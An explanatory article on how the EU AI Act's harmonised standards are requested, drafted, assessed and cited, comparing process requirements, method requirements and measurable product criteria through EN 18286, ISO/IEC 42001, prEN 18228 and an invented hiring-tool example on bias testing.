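# Process requirements or measurable product criteria in the EU AI Act's harmonised standards

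## How a technical standard becomes proof of compliance with the AI Act

The AI Act, Regulation (EU) 2024/1689, is the European Union's general law on artificial intelligence. It entered into force on 1 August 2024. Its heaviest duties concern high-risk AI systems, which are systems used for purposes the Act lists as dangerous to health, safety or fundamental rights, such as hiring or law enforcement. Most of these duties fall on the provider, the company or body that develops a system, or has it developed, and places it on the market or puts it into service under its own name. Articles 9 to 15 set out very general essential requirements for these systems, from risk management and data quality to accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity. Article 15, for instance, requires an "appropriate level" of accuracy without giving a figure.

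Technical standards are supposed to supply the detail of the AI Act's requirements. Two private bodies draft them, CEN (the European Committee for Standardisation) and CENELEC, its electrotechnical counterpart. Some people want the standards to set rules for how a company organises its work, as the international standard ISO/IEC 42001 does, while others want testable requirements for the AI system itself.

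EU product law has divided the work this way since 1985, largely confining itself to essential requirements and leaving the technical detail to standards. Gornet and Maxwell (2024) point out in *The European approach to regulating AI through technical standards* that before the AI Act, nobody had used this method to attest compliance with fundamental rights.

### From the request to the Official Journal

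The process starts with a standardisation request, a formal order from the European Commission. CEN-CENELEC's *From policy to practice* (2026), written for newly appointed officers of the two bodies, explains that the Official Journal of the EU can never list a standard without such a request. CEN and CENELEC may decline a request. They accepted the one for the AI Act and gave the work to JTC 21, a joint committee they had set up in June 2021. Experts join the committee through their national standards bodies. A finished draft goes to a public enquiry and then to a formal vote of the CEN and CENELEC members.

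European Commission officials observe the drafting of the standards. In its February 2026 reply to the European Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about EU institutions, the Commission said seven officials were registered as observers, five of them from the AI Office unit that supervises the Act. They explain the law and flag problems early, but they have no vote and write none of the text.

A harmonised standard is a European standard drafted at the Commission's request to support an EU law. It has no special legal force when CEN and CENELEC adopt it. The blogger adamleonsmith stresses this in *Understanding the different types of standards relevant to EU AI Act compliance* because practitioners often get it wrong, and notes that the two bodies could in theory adopt a standard that is blank or mistaken. The Commission therefore assesses the text and, if satisfied, publishes the standard's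 reference in the Official Journal. This citation gives the standard its legal effect. Even afterwards, the European Parliament or a member state can object, and the Commission then decides whether to keep, restrict or withdraw the citation.

EN 18286:2026, on quality management systems, was the first AI Act standard to be both adopted and cited. Digital Policy Alert's *CEN-CENELEC standard on quality management system for EU AI Act regulatory purposes* dates its adoption to 12 July 2026 and its citation, by Implementing Decision (EU) 2026/2274, to 14 October.

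### What a provider gains from following one

If an AI system follows a cited standard, the law presumes that it meets the requirements the standard covers, but no others. This presumption of conformity is rebuttable. The European Commission's FAQ on the AI Act standards describes it as a shift in the burden of proof, because the authorities have to show that the system does not conform. Annex Z of each harmonised standard matches the standard's clauses to provisions of the Act and must state which relevant requirements the standard leaves out.

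Providers do not have to use the harmonised standards. A provider may instead rely on an international standard or its own specification, but it must then argue, requirement by requirement, that the result satisfies the Act. Gornet and Maxwell consider this freedom rather theoretical. They cite the 2012 *Fra.Bo* judgment, in which the Court of Justice recognised that a standard can become mandatory in practice when every alternative costs more and takes longer.

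For some systems, standards also decide who does the checking. Every high-risk system needs a conformity assessment before it goes on the market. Under Article 43, as the legislature adopted it in 2024, providers of hiring tools carry this out themselves whether or not they use standards. Biometric systems, such as remote face recognition, are the exception. Their providers may choose self-assessment only if they have applied harmonised standards, or common specifications, which are technical rules that the Commission may adopt itself. Otherwise they must bring in a notified body, an outside assessor that a member state has designated. This happens in the following cases:

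- no harmonised standard exists and no common specifications are available;
- a standard exists, but the provider has ignored it or applied only part of it;
- common specifications exist, but the provider has not applied them;
- the Commission has cited the standard with a restriction, in which case the outside assessment concerns the restricted part.

A company that makes biometric systems, such as face recognition, and follows only EN 18286 still needs a notified body to assess its compliance. Article 43 makes self-assessment of these systems depend on standards for the requirements on the system itself, whereas EN 18286 supports the separate duty in Article 17 to run a quality management system.

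### Three kinds of requirement

Take a tool that ranks job applications. The figures below are invented.

A *process requirement* is a rule on what an organisation must do, document or assign, regardless of how the resulting system scores. For the hiring tool, such a rule would require the provider to name a manager who reviews the tool for sex bias every six months and keeps minutes.

A *method requirement* governs how the provider chooses, runs and reports a test, but doesn't set the passing score. For example, the provider of a hiring tool might have to run it on 5,000 past applications that recruiters have graded, calculate how often it rejects suitable women and suitable men, and report both rates with their margins of error.

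A *product criterion* is a testable property of the AI system itself, with a required level. For example, the rejection rate on that same test may be at most two percentage points higher for suitable women than for suitable men.

Now suppose that the tool rejects 30% of the suitable women and 18% of the suitable men. The provider can satisfy the process requirement by holding the reviews, and the method requirement by honestly reporting the twelve-point gap. Only the product criterion keeps the tool off the market. But somebody has to justify setting the limit at two points rather than one or five, and the criterion only covers harm that the test measures.

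The presumption of conformity works the same way for all three. If the Commission cited an accuracy standard that only required providers to hold meetings and keep minutes, a provider that did so would get the same presumption as one whose system had passed a demanding test. An authority that doubted the system would have to prove it inadequate without an agreed threshold to measure it against. A great deal therefore depends on which standards the Commission requests and which it is willing to cite.

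### What the Commission ordered

The Commission has placed the order twice. The first request, M/593, carries the document number C(2023)3215 and dates from May 2023, when the Act was still a proposal. The second, M/613 or C(2025)3871, replaced it on 23 June 2025. In this text, the European Commission's *Commission Implementing Decision of 23.6.2025 on a standardisation request* (2025), the Commission aligned the order with the final Act and set a new deadline of 31 August 2025, which CEN and CENELEC also missed. It kept the scope, the list of deliverables and the technical content of the 2023 request. There are ten deliverables:

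| Subject of the standard | Article of the Act |
|---|---|
| Risk management | 9 |
| Governance and quality of datasets | 10 |
| Record keeping through logging | 12 |
| Transparency and information for users | 13 |
| Human oversight | 14 |
| Accuracy | 15(3) |
| Robustness | 15(4) |
| Cybersecurity | 15(5) |
| Quality management, including monitoring after sale | 17 |
| Conformity assessment | 43 |

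Technical documentation (Article 11) has no standard of its own. The Commission told CEN and CENELEC to cover it in the other standards, especially the one on quality management.

The request uses the definition of risk in Article 3 of the Act, which combines the probability of harm with its severity. This definition affects which international standards can be used. According to Gornet and Maxwell, almost 33% of CEN's publications come from the international body ISO and 73% of CENELEC's from IEC, its electrotechnical counterpart, so adopting an existing international standard would have been normal practice. The European Commission allowed this here only if the text is compatible with the purpose and approach of the Act, including its definitions, its obligations and the values of the Union. Where definitions differ, Annex Z must state that the Act's prevail. A clause that only refers to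 another standard may not be presented as covering the legal requirement that the other standard addresses. The Commission has since judged ISO/IEC 42001 unsuitable for Article 17, partly because its concept of risk differs from the Act's.

The request is much less firm on the choice between process and product. It calls for "technology-based, process-based or methodology-based technical specifications of safety and performance requirements", and the "or" allows every kind of requirement described above. The next sentence calls for testing methods and "objectively verifiable criteria", but it begins with "Where applicable", so it does not settle the choice in favour of measurement. Both sides can quote the request, since a recital calls harmonised standards "performance-based" and another passage refers to "process requirements" as a normal part of what the standards will cover.

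The clause on accuracy is the most specific, and it leans towards method requirements. Standards must ensure an appropriate level of accuracy by requiring providers to select, declare, measure and validate their metrics and levels, so the provider chooses the level. Under the request, standards should also set out metrics for particular types of system, measured against "suitably defined levels", but only "where justified". This allows JTC 21 to write a product criterion but does not oblige it to.

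### How the Commission judges a draft

The assessment criteria are much stricter than the request. The Commission uses a checklist that it agreed with CEN and CENELEC, originally for the outside consultants who vetted standards on its behalf. For the AI Act, the Commission's own AI Office staff vet the standards, with support from the Joint Research Centre, its in-house science service. According to the Commission's summary of the checklist, a standard should be clear enough to leave no room for arbitrary choices. Its tests should be reproducible, so that a provider can demonstrate compliance in an objectively verifiable way. Its requirements should concern the design and properties of the product, not the competence or resources of an economic operator.

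Read literally, the checklist favours product criteria, with method requirements needed to support them. The hiring tool's six-monthly review would fail the last criterion. The test on 5,000 applications would probably pass on reproducibility, but it leaves open what counts as good enough, and that choice is arguably arbitrary.

In February 2025 about a dozen officials applied the checklist to every existing draft. They found problems with the granularity of the technical requirements, the way the standards fit together, and their structure and scope. The Commission gave no examples in its reply to the Ombudsman, so "granularity" could mean too much detail or too little, though too little seems more likely given the criterion on arbitrary choices. The officials could send comments, and the Commission can refuse to cite a standard that lacks a threshold, but it accepts that it has no power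 to dictate technical content, so it cannot write the threshold into the draft itself.

Article 17 fits this checklist badly because it obliges the provider, an economic operator, to maintain a documented quality management system. BSI, the British standards body, describes the new standard, EN 18286, as requirements and guidance for establishing, running and continually improving such a system (*EN 18286 provides a framework for AI quality management*, 2026). The draft, CEN-CENELEC's *prEN 18286*, has clauses on management responsibility, quality policy, and roles and authorities. These clauses clearly place requirements on an operator, but the Commission still cited the finished standard.

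The sensible explanation is that the product criterion does not apply where the law itself regulates the organisation. The checklist also requires coherence with EU legislation, and a standard that placed no duties on the provider would not cover Article 17. If that is right, the citation of EN 18286 is weak evidence of whether process requirements would be enough for the rest of the Act. The answer may well differ from article to article. Article 9 obliges the provider to maintain a risk management system, which is largely process, although the remaining risk must also be reduced to an acceptable level. Article 12 requires the system to be capable of automatic logging, which a tester can check. Article 15 concerns how well the system performs, so a standard made up only of procedures would be hard to reconcile with the checklist.

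When the European Commission restated Article 40 in the 2025 request, it attached the presumption of conformity to Articles 9 to 15 but not to Article 17. In practice, however, the Commission treats Article 17 as a provision that a cited standard can cover. It examined ISO/IEC 42001 on that basis before it cited EN 18286.

### Cited standards as part of EU law

In *James Elliott Construction* (2016), a dispute over building material, the Court of Justice held that harmonised standards form part of EU law because of their legal effects. It also stressed the European Commission's duty to monitor the drafting in detail and verify the final text before publication. The Commission's response included a new template for its requests and guidance for the officials who check standards. It also moved citations of the standards from the Official Journal's C series, for notices, to the L series, for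 legislation.

A two-point limit on bias in a standard cited under the AI Act would therefore be part of EU law, and the Court could interpret it, even though a private committee chose the number. Gornet and Maxwell argue that standards cannot determine whether a system violates a fundamental right, because the answer depends too much on context and needs a judge. They think standards should encourage good governance practices instead. This is a serious objection to numerical limits on discrimination, but a much weaker one to product criteria for logging or resistance to hacking, where an engineer can determine whether a system meets them.

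The second judgment, *Public.Resource.Org* (March 2024), concerns access to standards. CEN and CENELEC hold copyright in their standards, which their members sell. The Court found an overriding public interest in the disclosure of harmonised standards that form part of EU law, so people bound by such a standard can ask the Commission to let them read it. The Commission argues that the ruling does not cover drafts, agendas or minutes because these have no legal effect. The European Ombudsman's *Meeting concerning how the European Commission ensures transparency, inclusiveness and accountability* (2026) notes that the Court did not address agendas, minutes or lists of participants.

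The campaign group Corporate Europe Observatory had complained to the European Ombudsman about these documents and about the undisclosed affiliations of JTC 21's experts. *How the European Commission ensures transparency and accountability* (2026), the Ombudsman's decision of 25 November, found no maladministration and judged the Commission's review of the standards' substance meaningful, but urged the Commission to press the standards bodies for more openness. CEN-CENELEC's rules still keep working documents inside the committees. If a cited standard eventually contains a threshold for a hiring tool, a rejected applicant will be able to read the threshold but probably not the minutes of the meetings that produced it.

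## Management-system standards and the requirements they can meet

The international bodies ISO and IEC published ISO/IEC 42001 in December 2023, almost three years before the Commission cited its first AI Act standard. It is a management-system standard, which sets requirements for an organisation's policies, responsibilities and reviews. Any organisation that develops, sells or uses AI can apply it, whether or not its systems are high-risk.

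### How ISO/IEC 42001 works

If the company behind the hiring tool adopts the standard, its management decides which activities and AI systems to include, issues an AI policy and names the people responsible for carrying it out. The company then assesses its AI risks and chooses measures against them. Annex A of the standard lists 38 controls, such as recording where training data came from or giving staff a way to report concerns. The company must compare its measures with this list and explain in writing why it has included or left out each control. It also has to assess how its systems could affect individuals, groups and society. It then carries out its plans, audits itself at intervals, reports the findings to management and corrects any problems.

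Nearly all of these are process requirements. One control is closer to a method requirement because it makes the company document how it verifies and validates an AI system and specify criteria for doing so. But the standard doesn't set the test size or the passing score. The hypothetical tool that rejects 30% of suitable women and 18% of suitable men could pass an audit if the company had assessed the gap, recorded a decision about it and assigned someone to follow it up.

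A company can also ask an independent body to certify that its management system, within a stated scope, met the standard at the time of the audit. Auditors look at records from particular AI projects, so a certificate is some evidence of careful work. But it is not a test result for the hiring tool, and it gives no presumption of conformity under the AI Act, because the Commission has not cited ISO/IEC 42001.

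### The case for building on it

A company that sells the same hiring tool in Europe, Canada and Japan would rather run one management system than three. If it already holds an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate, its auditors could probably extend their work to the AI Act for less than a newcomer would spend starting from nothing. ISO/IEC 42001 was already finished, while CEN and CENELEC did not adopt their own quality-management standard until July 2026. Its clauses are also general enough to fit a hiring tool, a credit-scoring model and an exam-grading system, which have few tests in common. Trade law favours international standards too, because the World Trade Organization's agreement on technical barriers obliges governments to base technical regulations on them unless they would be ineffective or inappropriate for the purpose.

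These are good arguments for using international texts wherever they fit. The European Commission agrees, and its FAQ describes international standards as the preferred basis for European ones. But the arguments don't show that ISO/IEC 42001 should suffice for the Act. For that, a well-run organisation would have to reliably produce systems that meet Articles 9 to 15, and a company can sell worldwide, hold a certificate and still have a twelve-point gap. The argument from speed is also limited, because ISO/IEC 42001 contains no accuracy levels that JTC 21 could have copied to save time.

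### Risks to the company and risks to applicants

In May 2023, before ISO/IEC 42001 came out, researchers at the Commission's Joint Research Centre (JRC) compared the standards that JTC 21 was considering with the proposed Act in *Analysis of the preliminary AI standardisation work plan* (Soler Garrido, Fano Yela and colleagues, 2023). They found that international standards already covered part of the Act's requirements and that JTC 21 planned European standards for many of the remaining gaps.

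The JRC's later brief, *Harmonised Standards for the European AI Act* (Soler Garrido, De Nigris and colleagues, 2024), is more critical. It argues that international standards tend to protect the objectives of organisations that use AI, while the Act protects the health, safety and fundamental rights of individuals. It therefore says that European standards should also focus on the system and the product. It adds that ISO/IEC 42001 contains some relevant technical and organisational clauses, which a European standard could reference. The brief presents its authors' views, not the Commission's.

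ISO/IEC 42001 and the AI Act define risk differently, which can lead to different decisions about the same tool. The standard defines risk as the "effect of uncertainty" and has a company look for risks that help or hinder its own AI objectives, while the Act's definition concerns the probability and severity of harm.

Suppose 1,000 suitable women apply through the hiring tool each year. It rejects 300 of them but would reject only 180 if it treated them like the men, so 120 women lose their chance of an interview because of the gap. The company also estimates a 2% chance per year of a discrimination claim costing €400,000. Its expected loss is €8,000 a year, and it can buy insurance. The business risk is then more or less under control, but the risk the Act covers is unchanged, because the same 120 women are still rejected.

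The contrast is less stark in practice than this example suggests. ISO/IEC 42001 requires the company to consider the consequences for individuals and society, so a conscientious team would find the 120 women. But the company's own objectives determine which risks it looks for, and the standard leaves it much freedom in what to do about them. The JRC's criticism is therefore right that the standard starts from the company's objectives, but somewhat unfair if taken to mean that ISO/IEC 42001 ignores the people affected.

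The European Commission says in its FAQ that ISO/IEC 42001 helps organisations set up an AI management system, but that the standard's goals and definitions are "not aligned" with the quality management system required by Article 17 of the Act. The Commission therefore requested a separate standard. Its assessment concerns only Article 17. It did not fault the international rules on roles, audits or corrective action, and JTC 21 later reused several of them.

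### When JTC 21 writes its own text

CEN and CENELEC can adopt an international standard in full, adapt it or write a new one. Under the Vienna Agreement between CEN and ISO, European standards can also reference international ones. JTC 21 uses more than one of these routes. CEN-CENELEC's October 2025 draft of EN 18286 lists two joint projects with ISO and IEC as related standards, on logging (prEN ISO/IEC 24970) and on evaluating language-processing systems (prEN ISO/IEC 23282). The standards on risk management, datasets, bias, cybersecurity and quality management are European.

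This division is roughly logical. Deciding what an AI system should log is largely a technical problem that engineers can solve in the same way inside and outside Europe, but European law has much more influence on which risks to a job applicant are acceptable. The standard on evaluating computer vision is an exception, because it is also a European text even though its subject is as technical as language processing.

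Writing separate standards takes time. The JRC brief reports that JTC 21 often struggled to agree on new projects and their scope, which led to delays. Separate standards also create extra work for companies, which may have to keep two sets of definitions and show two groups of auditors how the same procedure meets different clauses. But if JTC 21 had adopted ISO/IEC 42001 unchanged, somebody would still have had to write the missing rules for Article 17, and providers would have had to work out where each of the two concepts of risk applied.

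The October 2025 draft is meant to limit the duplication. It doesn't require a separate quality management system, so a medical device maker, for instance, can build the new rules into the system it already runs under ISO 13485, the sector's quality management standard. Two annexes match the draft's clauses to ISO 9001, the general quality management standard, and to ISO/IEC 42001.

### What EN 18286 requires

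The finished text of EN 18286 differs at least slightly from the October 2025 public-enquiry draft. According to StandICT.eu's *Artificial intelligence*, a catalogue entry from an initiative that supports European standards experts, the scope of the finished standard is primarily organisations that place high-risk AI systems on the market or put them into service. The draft referred to providers of AI systems in general. The clause numbers and details below come from the draft.

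In the draft, quality means that the system fulfils the regulatory requirements, including the protection of fundamental rights, whereas in ISO 9001 quality includes what customers expect. A hiring tool that satisfied employers but violated the AI Act would have low quality under the draft's definition.

The core of the draft is a procedure for turning the law into tests:

1. The provider identifies every legal requirement that applies to the tool (clause 4.2).
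2. For each essential requirement, it chooses a cited standard, common specifications, another standard or its own solution. If it relies on another standard or its own solution, it must justify this in writing with objective evidence (4.4).
3. It translates the law into requirements for the tool that are complete, unambiguous and possible to verify or validate (8.3).
4. It writes a test plan with reproducible conditions, which must contain numerical limits, ranges or other verifiable measures for accepting the results (8.4).
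5. After release, it monitors the tool and defines what counts as a breach of its quality objectives (9.4).

The rule on test plans is a method requirement, and it is more demanding than the corresponding control in ISO/IEC 42001. The provider must set the pass limit before running a test, but it chooses that limit itself. If it sets a maximum gap of fifteen percentage points between women and men, a tool with a twelve-point gap passes. Under the draft, the tool's requirements must reflect the Act, so an auditor could object that a fifteen-point limit does so poorly. But the draft contains no figure that could settle the matter.

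Other clauses are process requirements. Top management must adopt a quality policy, provide resources and assign responsibilities, including a specific role for approving measures against risk. The provider must check that its staff are competent and evaluate its suppliers, which matters if it builds a hiring tool on another company's model. It also needs a procedure for reporting serious incidents within two days if they involve critical infrastructure, ten days if someone dies and fifteen days in all other cases.

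The draft is weaker on consulting the people affected. It only recommends that providers consider doing so, both when they conceive a system and when they validate it. An accompanying example calls it "essential" to consult workers and their representatives about a recruitment tool, but an example in a standard creates no obligation, so a provider could skip the consultation and still conform.

Parts of the draft come from ISO/IEC 42001. Notes in the draft identify the clauses on management responsibility, quality policy and quality objectives as modified versions of the international text, and the paragraph on documenting corrective action is identical. According to the comparison table, two parts have no counterpart in ISO/IEC 42001: the strategy for complying with the law, and the whole clause on operation, which covers suppliers, changes, monitoring after sale and incidents. The table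 probably exaggerates the difference, because Annex A of ISO/IEC 42001 has controls on suppliers and monitoring. But a company may leave those controls out if it can justify the decision, whereas the draft's requirements are mandatory for anyone who wants to conform.

ANEC, which represents consumers in European standardisation, welcomed the standard in a statement in CEN-CENELEC's *First Standard Approved under the AI Act* (2026). It said the standard turns legal requirements into practical, verifiable processes and will give consumers stronger safeguards against unsafe or unfair AI. ANEC's experts helped write the standard, so its assessment isn't independent. The claim about verifiable processes seems fair, but the claim about safeguards is a prediction about results, which depend heavily on the limits that providers choose.

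### What its citation covers

Since the Commission cited EN 18286 in October 2026, a provider that follows the standard benefits from the presumption of conformity, within the limits of Annex ZA. In the draft, CEN-CENELEC claimed coverage of the following provisions:

- **Article 17(1)**, with all thirteen elements of the quality management system. One of them, the risk management system, counts only if that system itself complies with Article 9.
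- **Article 72**, on monitoring a system after sale.
- **The first sentence of Article 11(1)**, under which the provider must draw up the technical documentation before release and keep it up to date.

The draft expressly excludes Article 17(2), under which the quality management system should be proportionate to the provider's size. A small company can still scale down its procedures, but it gets no presumption that it has done so correctly. The draft also claims no coverage of Articles 9, 10 or 12 to 15.

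Compliance with EN 18286 therefore supports no presumption that the hiring tool is accurate, secure or trained on suitable data. CEN-CENELEC's announcement, *EN 18286 in the Spotlight*, doesn't claim otherwise. It says the standard "changes everything" but presents it as one of the first building blocks in a larger set.

### The draft standard on risk management

A separate draft standard, prEN 18228, covers the risk management system that EN 18286 presupposes. The version submitted for public enquiry in May 2026, CEN-CENELEC's *AI Risk Management* (2026), answers the JRC's main criticism by addressing risks to health, safety and fundamental rights and excluding the management of risks faced by organisations. It builds on product-safety practice and adopts the Act's concept of risk.

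The provider identifies possible harms from intended use and foreseeable misuse, estimates the risks and compares them with criteria for what is acceptable. It then reduces the risks and evaluates those that remain, first individually and then overall. The draft also has a chapter on testing, with sections on test plans, tests under real-world conditions and reporting.

The draft requires providers to set objective criteria for acceptable risk, but according to its scope it "does not specify acceptable risk levels". For the hiring tool, an assessor could check whether the company had set a criterion, had evidence to support it and had kept the remaining risk below it. A careless provider could fail these checks. But the assessor could not use the standard to show that 120 wrongly rejected women a year are too many if the company had set its limit at 150.

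This can reasonably be defended, because one standard has to serve hiring tools, exam-grading systems and systems that control critical infrastructure, and no single level of acceptable risk would make sense for all of them. The JRC brief also accepts that a standard need not prescribe specific measures against risk for every system. But it calls for explicit requirements on outcomes as well as processes, and a criterion that each provider writes for itself only partly meets that demand. The draft does contain annexes on objective evidence for such criteria and on interferences with fundamental rights, but both are informative, meaning that they offer guidance and impose no requirements.

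So prEN 18228, like ISO/IEC 42001, has the weakness of letting the organisation decide how much risk to accept. The European draft is still better for applicants, because a company has to justify the limit in terms of harm to them and can no longer treat the gap mainly as a question of its own legal costs.

### Which articles an organisational standard can satisfy

Organisational rules alone can largely satisfy only one of Articles 9 to 17, which is Article 17. Each of the others imposes at least one requirement that depends on the system, its data or the content of its documentation. The table shows how far organisational rules can satisfy each article.

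| Article | What organisational rules can settle | What they leave open |
|---|---|---|
| 9, risk management | Procedures, responsibilities and records | Whether the remaining risk is acceptable |
| 10, data | How staff collect, label and check data | Whether the data are representative enough |
| 11, technical documentation | That the file exists and is up to date | Whether its contents demonstrate compliance |
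| 12, logging | Who keeps and reviews the logs | Whether the system records the necessary events |
| 13, transparency | Who writes and updates the instructions | Whether users can interpret the output |
| 14, human oversight | Which skills and training the provider recommends | Whether a person can notice an error and override the system |
| 15, accuracy, robustness, cybersecurity | Who plans and approves the tests | Whether the system performs well enough and withstands attacks |
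| 16, general duties of providers | Record keeping and corrective action | Whether the system meets Articles 9 to 15, which Article 16 also demands |
| 17, quality management | Nearly everything | Whether the risk management system complies with Article 9 |

Article 9 is the closest to the borderline. Much of it describes a continuous process, and a good organisational standard could cover most of its text. But it also requires providers to test against metrics and thresholds that they defined in advance and that suit the intended purpose. Deciding whether a fifteen-point limit suits a hiring tool requires a judgement about the tool, even if the company has documented its choice carefully.

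ISO/IEC 42001 alone is not enough to meet even Article 17, because it contains neither the Act's deadlines for reporting incidents nor a strategy for complying with the Act's essential requirements. A certified company can probably keep its role descriptions, internal audits and corrective action procedure. It will have to revise its risk assessment and add the missing parts, but this is much less work than starting again.

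## Measuring accuracy, robustness and bias, and deciding what is good enough

Article 10 of the AI Act requires the datasets used for a high-risk system to be relevant, sufficiently representative and, as far as possible, complete and free of errors. The provider must also look for biases in them that could lead to discrimination. Article 15 requires the system itself to be appropriately accurate for its purpose and as resilient as possible to errors and faults. The provider must state the accuracy level and the metrics used to measure it in the instructions for use. Neither article gives a figure for any of these requirements.

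The JRC paper *Harmonised Standards for the European AI Act* calls for standards that make providers choose suitable metrics and thresholds, support the choice with evidence and measure under defined conditions. But it acknowledges that it may not be possible to prescribe metrics and thresholds for every high-risk system. On robustness, too, it asks mainly for rules on how and where to test. These are mostly requirements on method. The paper is more open to fixing the content where systems resemble each other. For instance, a logging standard could list a minimum set of data points such as timestamps, software versions and user decisions.

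### One test and three kinds of requirement

The provider of another invented hiring tool tests it on 1,000 past applicants whom recruiters judged to be qualified. The tool passes 720 of the 800 applicants in group A (90%) and 170 of the 200 in group B (85%). Suppose it should pass at least 88% of qualified applicants overall, with a gap of at most three percentage points between the groups. The overall rate of 89% meets the minimum, but the five-point gap seems to break the limit.

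However, group B is small. The standard error of the gap is √(0.9 × 0.1 / 800 + 0.85 × 0.15 / 200), or about 2.7 points. This gives a 95% confidence interval, the range of gaps reasonably compatible with the data, from about −0.4 to 10.4 points. The true gap could be zero or three times the limit, so the test can't establish whether the tool meets the limit. If the tool had passed four more people from group B, the measured gap would have been exactly three points.

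Adding applicants from group A would hardly help, because even an unlimited number would leave an interval of roughly 0 to 10 points. To show that the true gap exceeds three points when the measured gap is five, the provider would need about 1,440 applicants from group B and 5,760 from group A, seven times as many as it tested.

| Kind of requirement | What a standard might demand | Result for this tool |
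|---|---|---|
| Process requirement | A named manager reviews the results for each group and records a decision | The provider conforms, even if the manager decides to sell the tool unchanged |
| Method requirement | The provider measures the gap to within two points either way and reports the interval | The provider must repeat the test with more applicants |
| Product criterion | The tool passes at least 88% overall, with a gap of at most three points | The result depends on how the standard treats uncertainty |

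If only the measured gap counts, the tool fails. If an assessor has to show that the gap exceeds three points, the tool passes, and providers have a reason to test as few people as possible. If the provider has to show that the gap is below three points, the tool fails. Under that last rule, even a tool with a measured pass rate of 90% in both groups would have to be tested on about 480 applicants from group B and 1,920 from group A to pass, and a small company may struggle to find that many. A numerical limit therefore needs a rule on who has to prove that the gap is above or below it. Choosing that rule is partly a value choice, because putting the burden of proof on the assessor exposes applicants to more risk, while putting it on providers raises their costs.

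The choice of metric matters just as much, because the same test results can make the gap between groups look small or large. Qualified people from group B pass at 94% of group A's rate, but they are rejected one and a half times as often. Neither figure covers unqualified applicants, so a useless tool that passed everybody would score perfectly. The minimum overall pass rate does at least stop the provider from closing the gap by rejecting 40 more qualified people from group A, since this would reduce the overall rate to 85%.

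Which errors matter most depends on how a system is used, and a single accuracy figure doesn't distinguish between types of error. *Lost in Vagueness* (Tamponi, Prunkl and colleagues, 2025) compares a filter that selects safe videos for children with a system that detects shoplifters. It is better for the filter to exclude some harmless videos than to show a harmful one, whereas a shop may accept false alarms to catch most thieves.

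### Why AI systems are hard to test

Robustness roughly means that performance stays stable when conditions change. Tamponi and colleagues argue that this is too vague to test until someone specifies which aspect of performance must stay stable and which changes the system must withstand. Both depend on the use, the data and the type of model. In medical imaging, for example, the relevant changes may include a different scanner or radiation dose, while a text classifier must handle typing errors and unfamiliar styles.

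Whether a drop in accuracy is acceptable can depend on where the system is used. In *Self-Certification of High-Risk AI Systems*, Autischer, Waxnegger and Kowald (2026) rebuilt and improved an emotion-recognition system for an interactive film, then tested it on altered images. It recognised 68% of expressions overall and stayed above 66% with most alterations, such as simulated head coverings, but fell to 55% when the images were blurred. The researchers accepted this because the installation's operators can control blur. The same drop would be much harder to accept in a system that has to work with whatever footage a street camera supplies.

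The Commission's checklist requires tests to be reproducible, but the same model can give different answers to the same input (Bisconti and Galisai, 2026, *Standards for trustworthy AI in the European Union*). A laboratory can often prevent this by fixing the random seeds, hardware and software versions, but the test conditions may then differ from those in which customers use the system.

They propose defining reproducibility as the stability of measured properties. A laboratory would measure the system under fixed conditions, then vary those conditions in a controlled way and report how much the results change. Safety-relevant metrics would need confidence intervals, and providers would supply a test environment in which outsiders could repeat the measurements. This seems a sensible reading of the checklist, because an authority needs to know whether the hiring tool's pass rates are stable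 and has little use for two identical sets of outputs. But it doesn't solve the problem of the small group B, whose confidence interval would be just as wide even if every laboratory got the same result.

A good result can also go out of date when a provider updates its model or when the system is used on different people or documents. Bisconti and Galisai want standards to specify what a provider must monitor continuously, what it must test periodically and which changes require a new assessment, because repeating every test after every update could be prohibitively expensive.

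A more basic difficulty is that engineers have to test the behaviour of most machine-learning systems as a whole, and the results are a weak guide to situations that the tests did not include. *AI and Product Safety Standards Under the EU AI Act*, an analysis for the Carnegie Endowment (Pouget and Zuhdi, 2024), compares these systems to a human body, and conventional software to an engine, whose parts engineers can check one by one.

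Documentation still does not replace testing. The first version of the emotion-recognition system had a documented accuracy of about 54%. When Autischer and colleagues examined it more closely, they found that its average confidence in its answers was only about 27%, which the accuracy figure did not show. The system was dividing its confidence almost evenly among four possible emotions.

*Assessing High-Risk AI Systems under the EU AI Act* (Buscemi, Deckenbrunnen and colleagues, 2025) treats controls on an organisation's processes and tests of a system's behaviour as complementary. Its list for robustness and accuracy contains five tests and two controls. But one of these tests assesses whether the system "has been exposed to extreme loads or edge cases" without setting a level of performance that the system must maintain. A standard could therefore contain many tests without setting any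 product criteria.

### General methods with limits for each sector

Because AI systems vary so much, the usual approach is to divide the work between two layers of standards. Bisconti and Galisai propose that general standards define families of tests and the evidence providers must keep, while sector standards add the limits. For example, a general robustness standard might describe how to test a system on unfamiliar data. A clinical standard would use that test and set the minimum share of sick patients that a diagnostic system must detect and the minimum share of healthy patients it must clear. A railway standard could use the same test with different limits.

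Tamponi and colleagues also want general and sector standards, but would add a shared repository of tests and benchmarks that providers could extend with their own methods. The repository would be quicker to update than a formal standard, but it would need an independent editor because providers have an interest in proposing tests that their systems pass.

EU rules can be very precise, as Pouget and Zuhdi show with the example of tests that diagnose conditions such as HIV. For these tests, the European Commission has specified the number of experiments, whether laypeople or experts carry them out, the metrics and the results a product must achieve. This leaves very little to the manufacturer's judgement. By comparison, an earlier JRC study rated eight promising AI standards as middling or poor in maturity and detail.

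They also describe IEC 61508, a general standard for the safety of electronic systems. It assigns each safety function to one of four levels according to the risk if it fails, and the level determines the performance required. This weakens the claim that a general standard cannot contain any limits. An AI standard could similarly demand larger tests and lower error rates from systems that can do more harm. Discrimination would be harder to grade this way, because people disagree about how serious a given gap is even when they agree on its size.

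The two-layer scheme works best in sectors that already have technical limits. Medicine and transport have regulators, test laboratories and long experience of deciding which failures are tolerable. Hiring has discrimination law, but no comparable technical limits for a sector standard to adopt. Bisconti and Galisai also warn that the authority for a sector and the authority for AI may each assume that the other is checking a system.

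Limits of this kind would belong mainly in two standards in JTC 21's programme, prEN 18229-2 on accuracy and robustness and the separate standard on bias. The standardisation request does not require either to include a pass level. In November 2025, Tamponi and colleagues judged that the planned standards still focused on general coverage and did not offer the range of technical options that the request calls for. The JRC researchers expected more specific requirements from the standards on language processing and computer vision. However, these standards cover types of technology rather than uses, and a language model that ranks job applicants needs different limits from one that sorts customer complaints.

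### Who may set a limit on discrimination

Even with perfect tests, JTC 21 would have to decide whether three points is the right limit for a hiring tool. A stricter limit protects more group B applicants, but it may keep off the market tools that treat them better than human recruiters do, and some ways of meeting it involve different pass marks for different groups. Measuring the size of these effects doesn't determine how much weight each should get.

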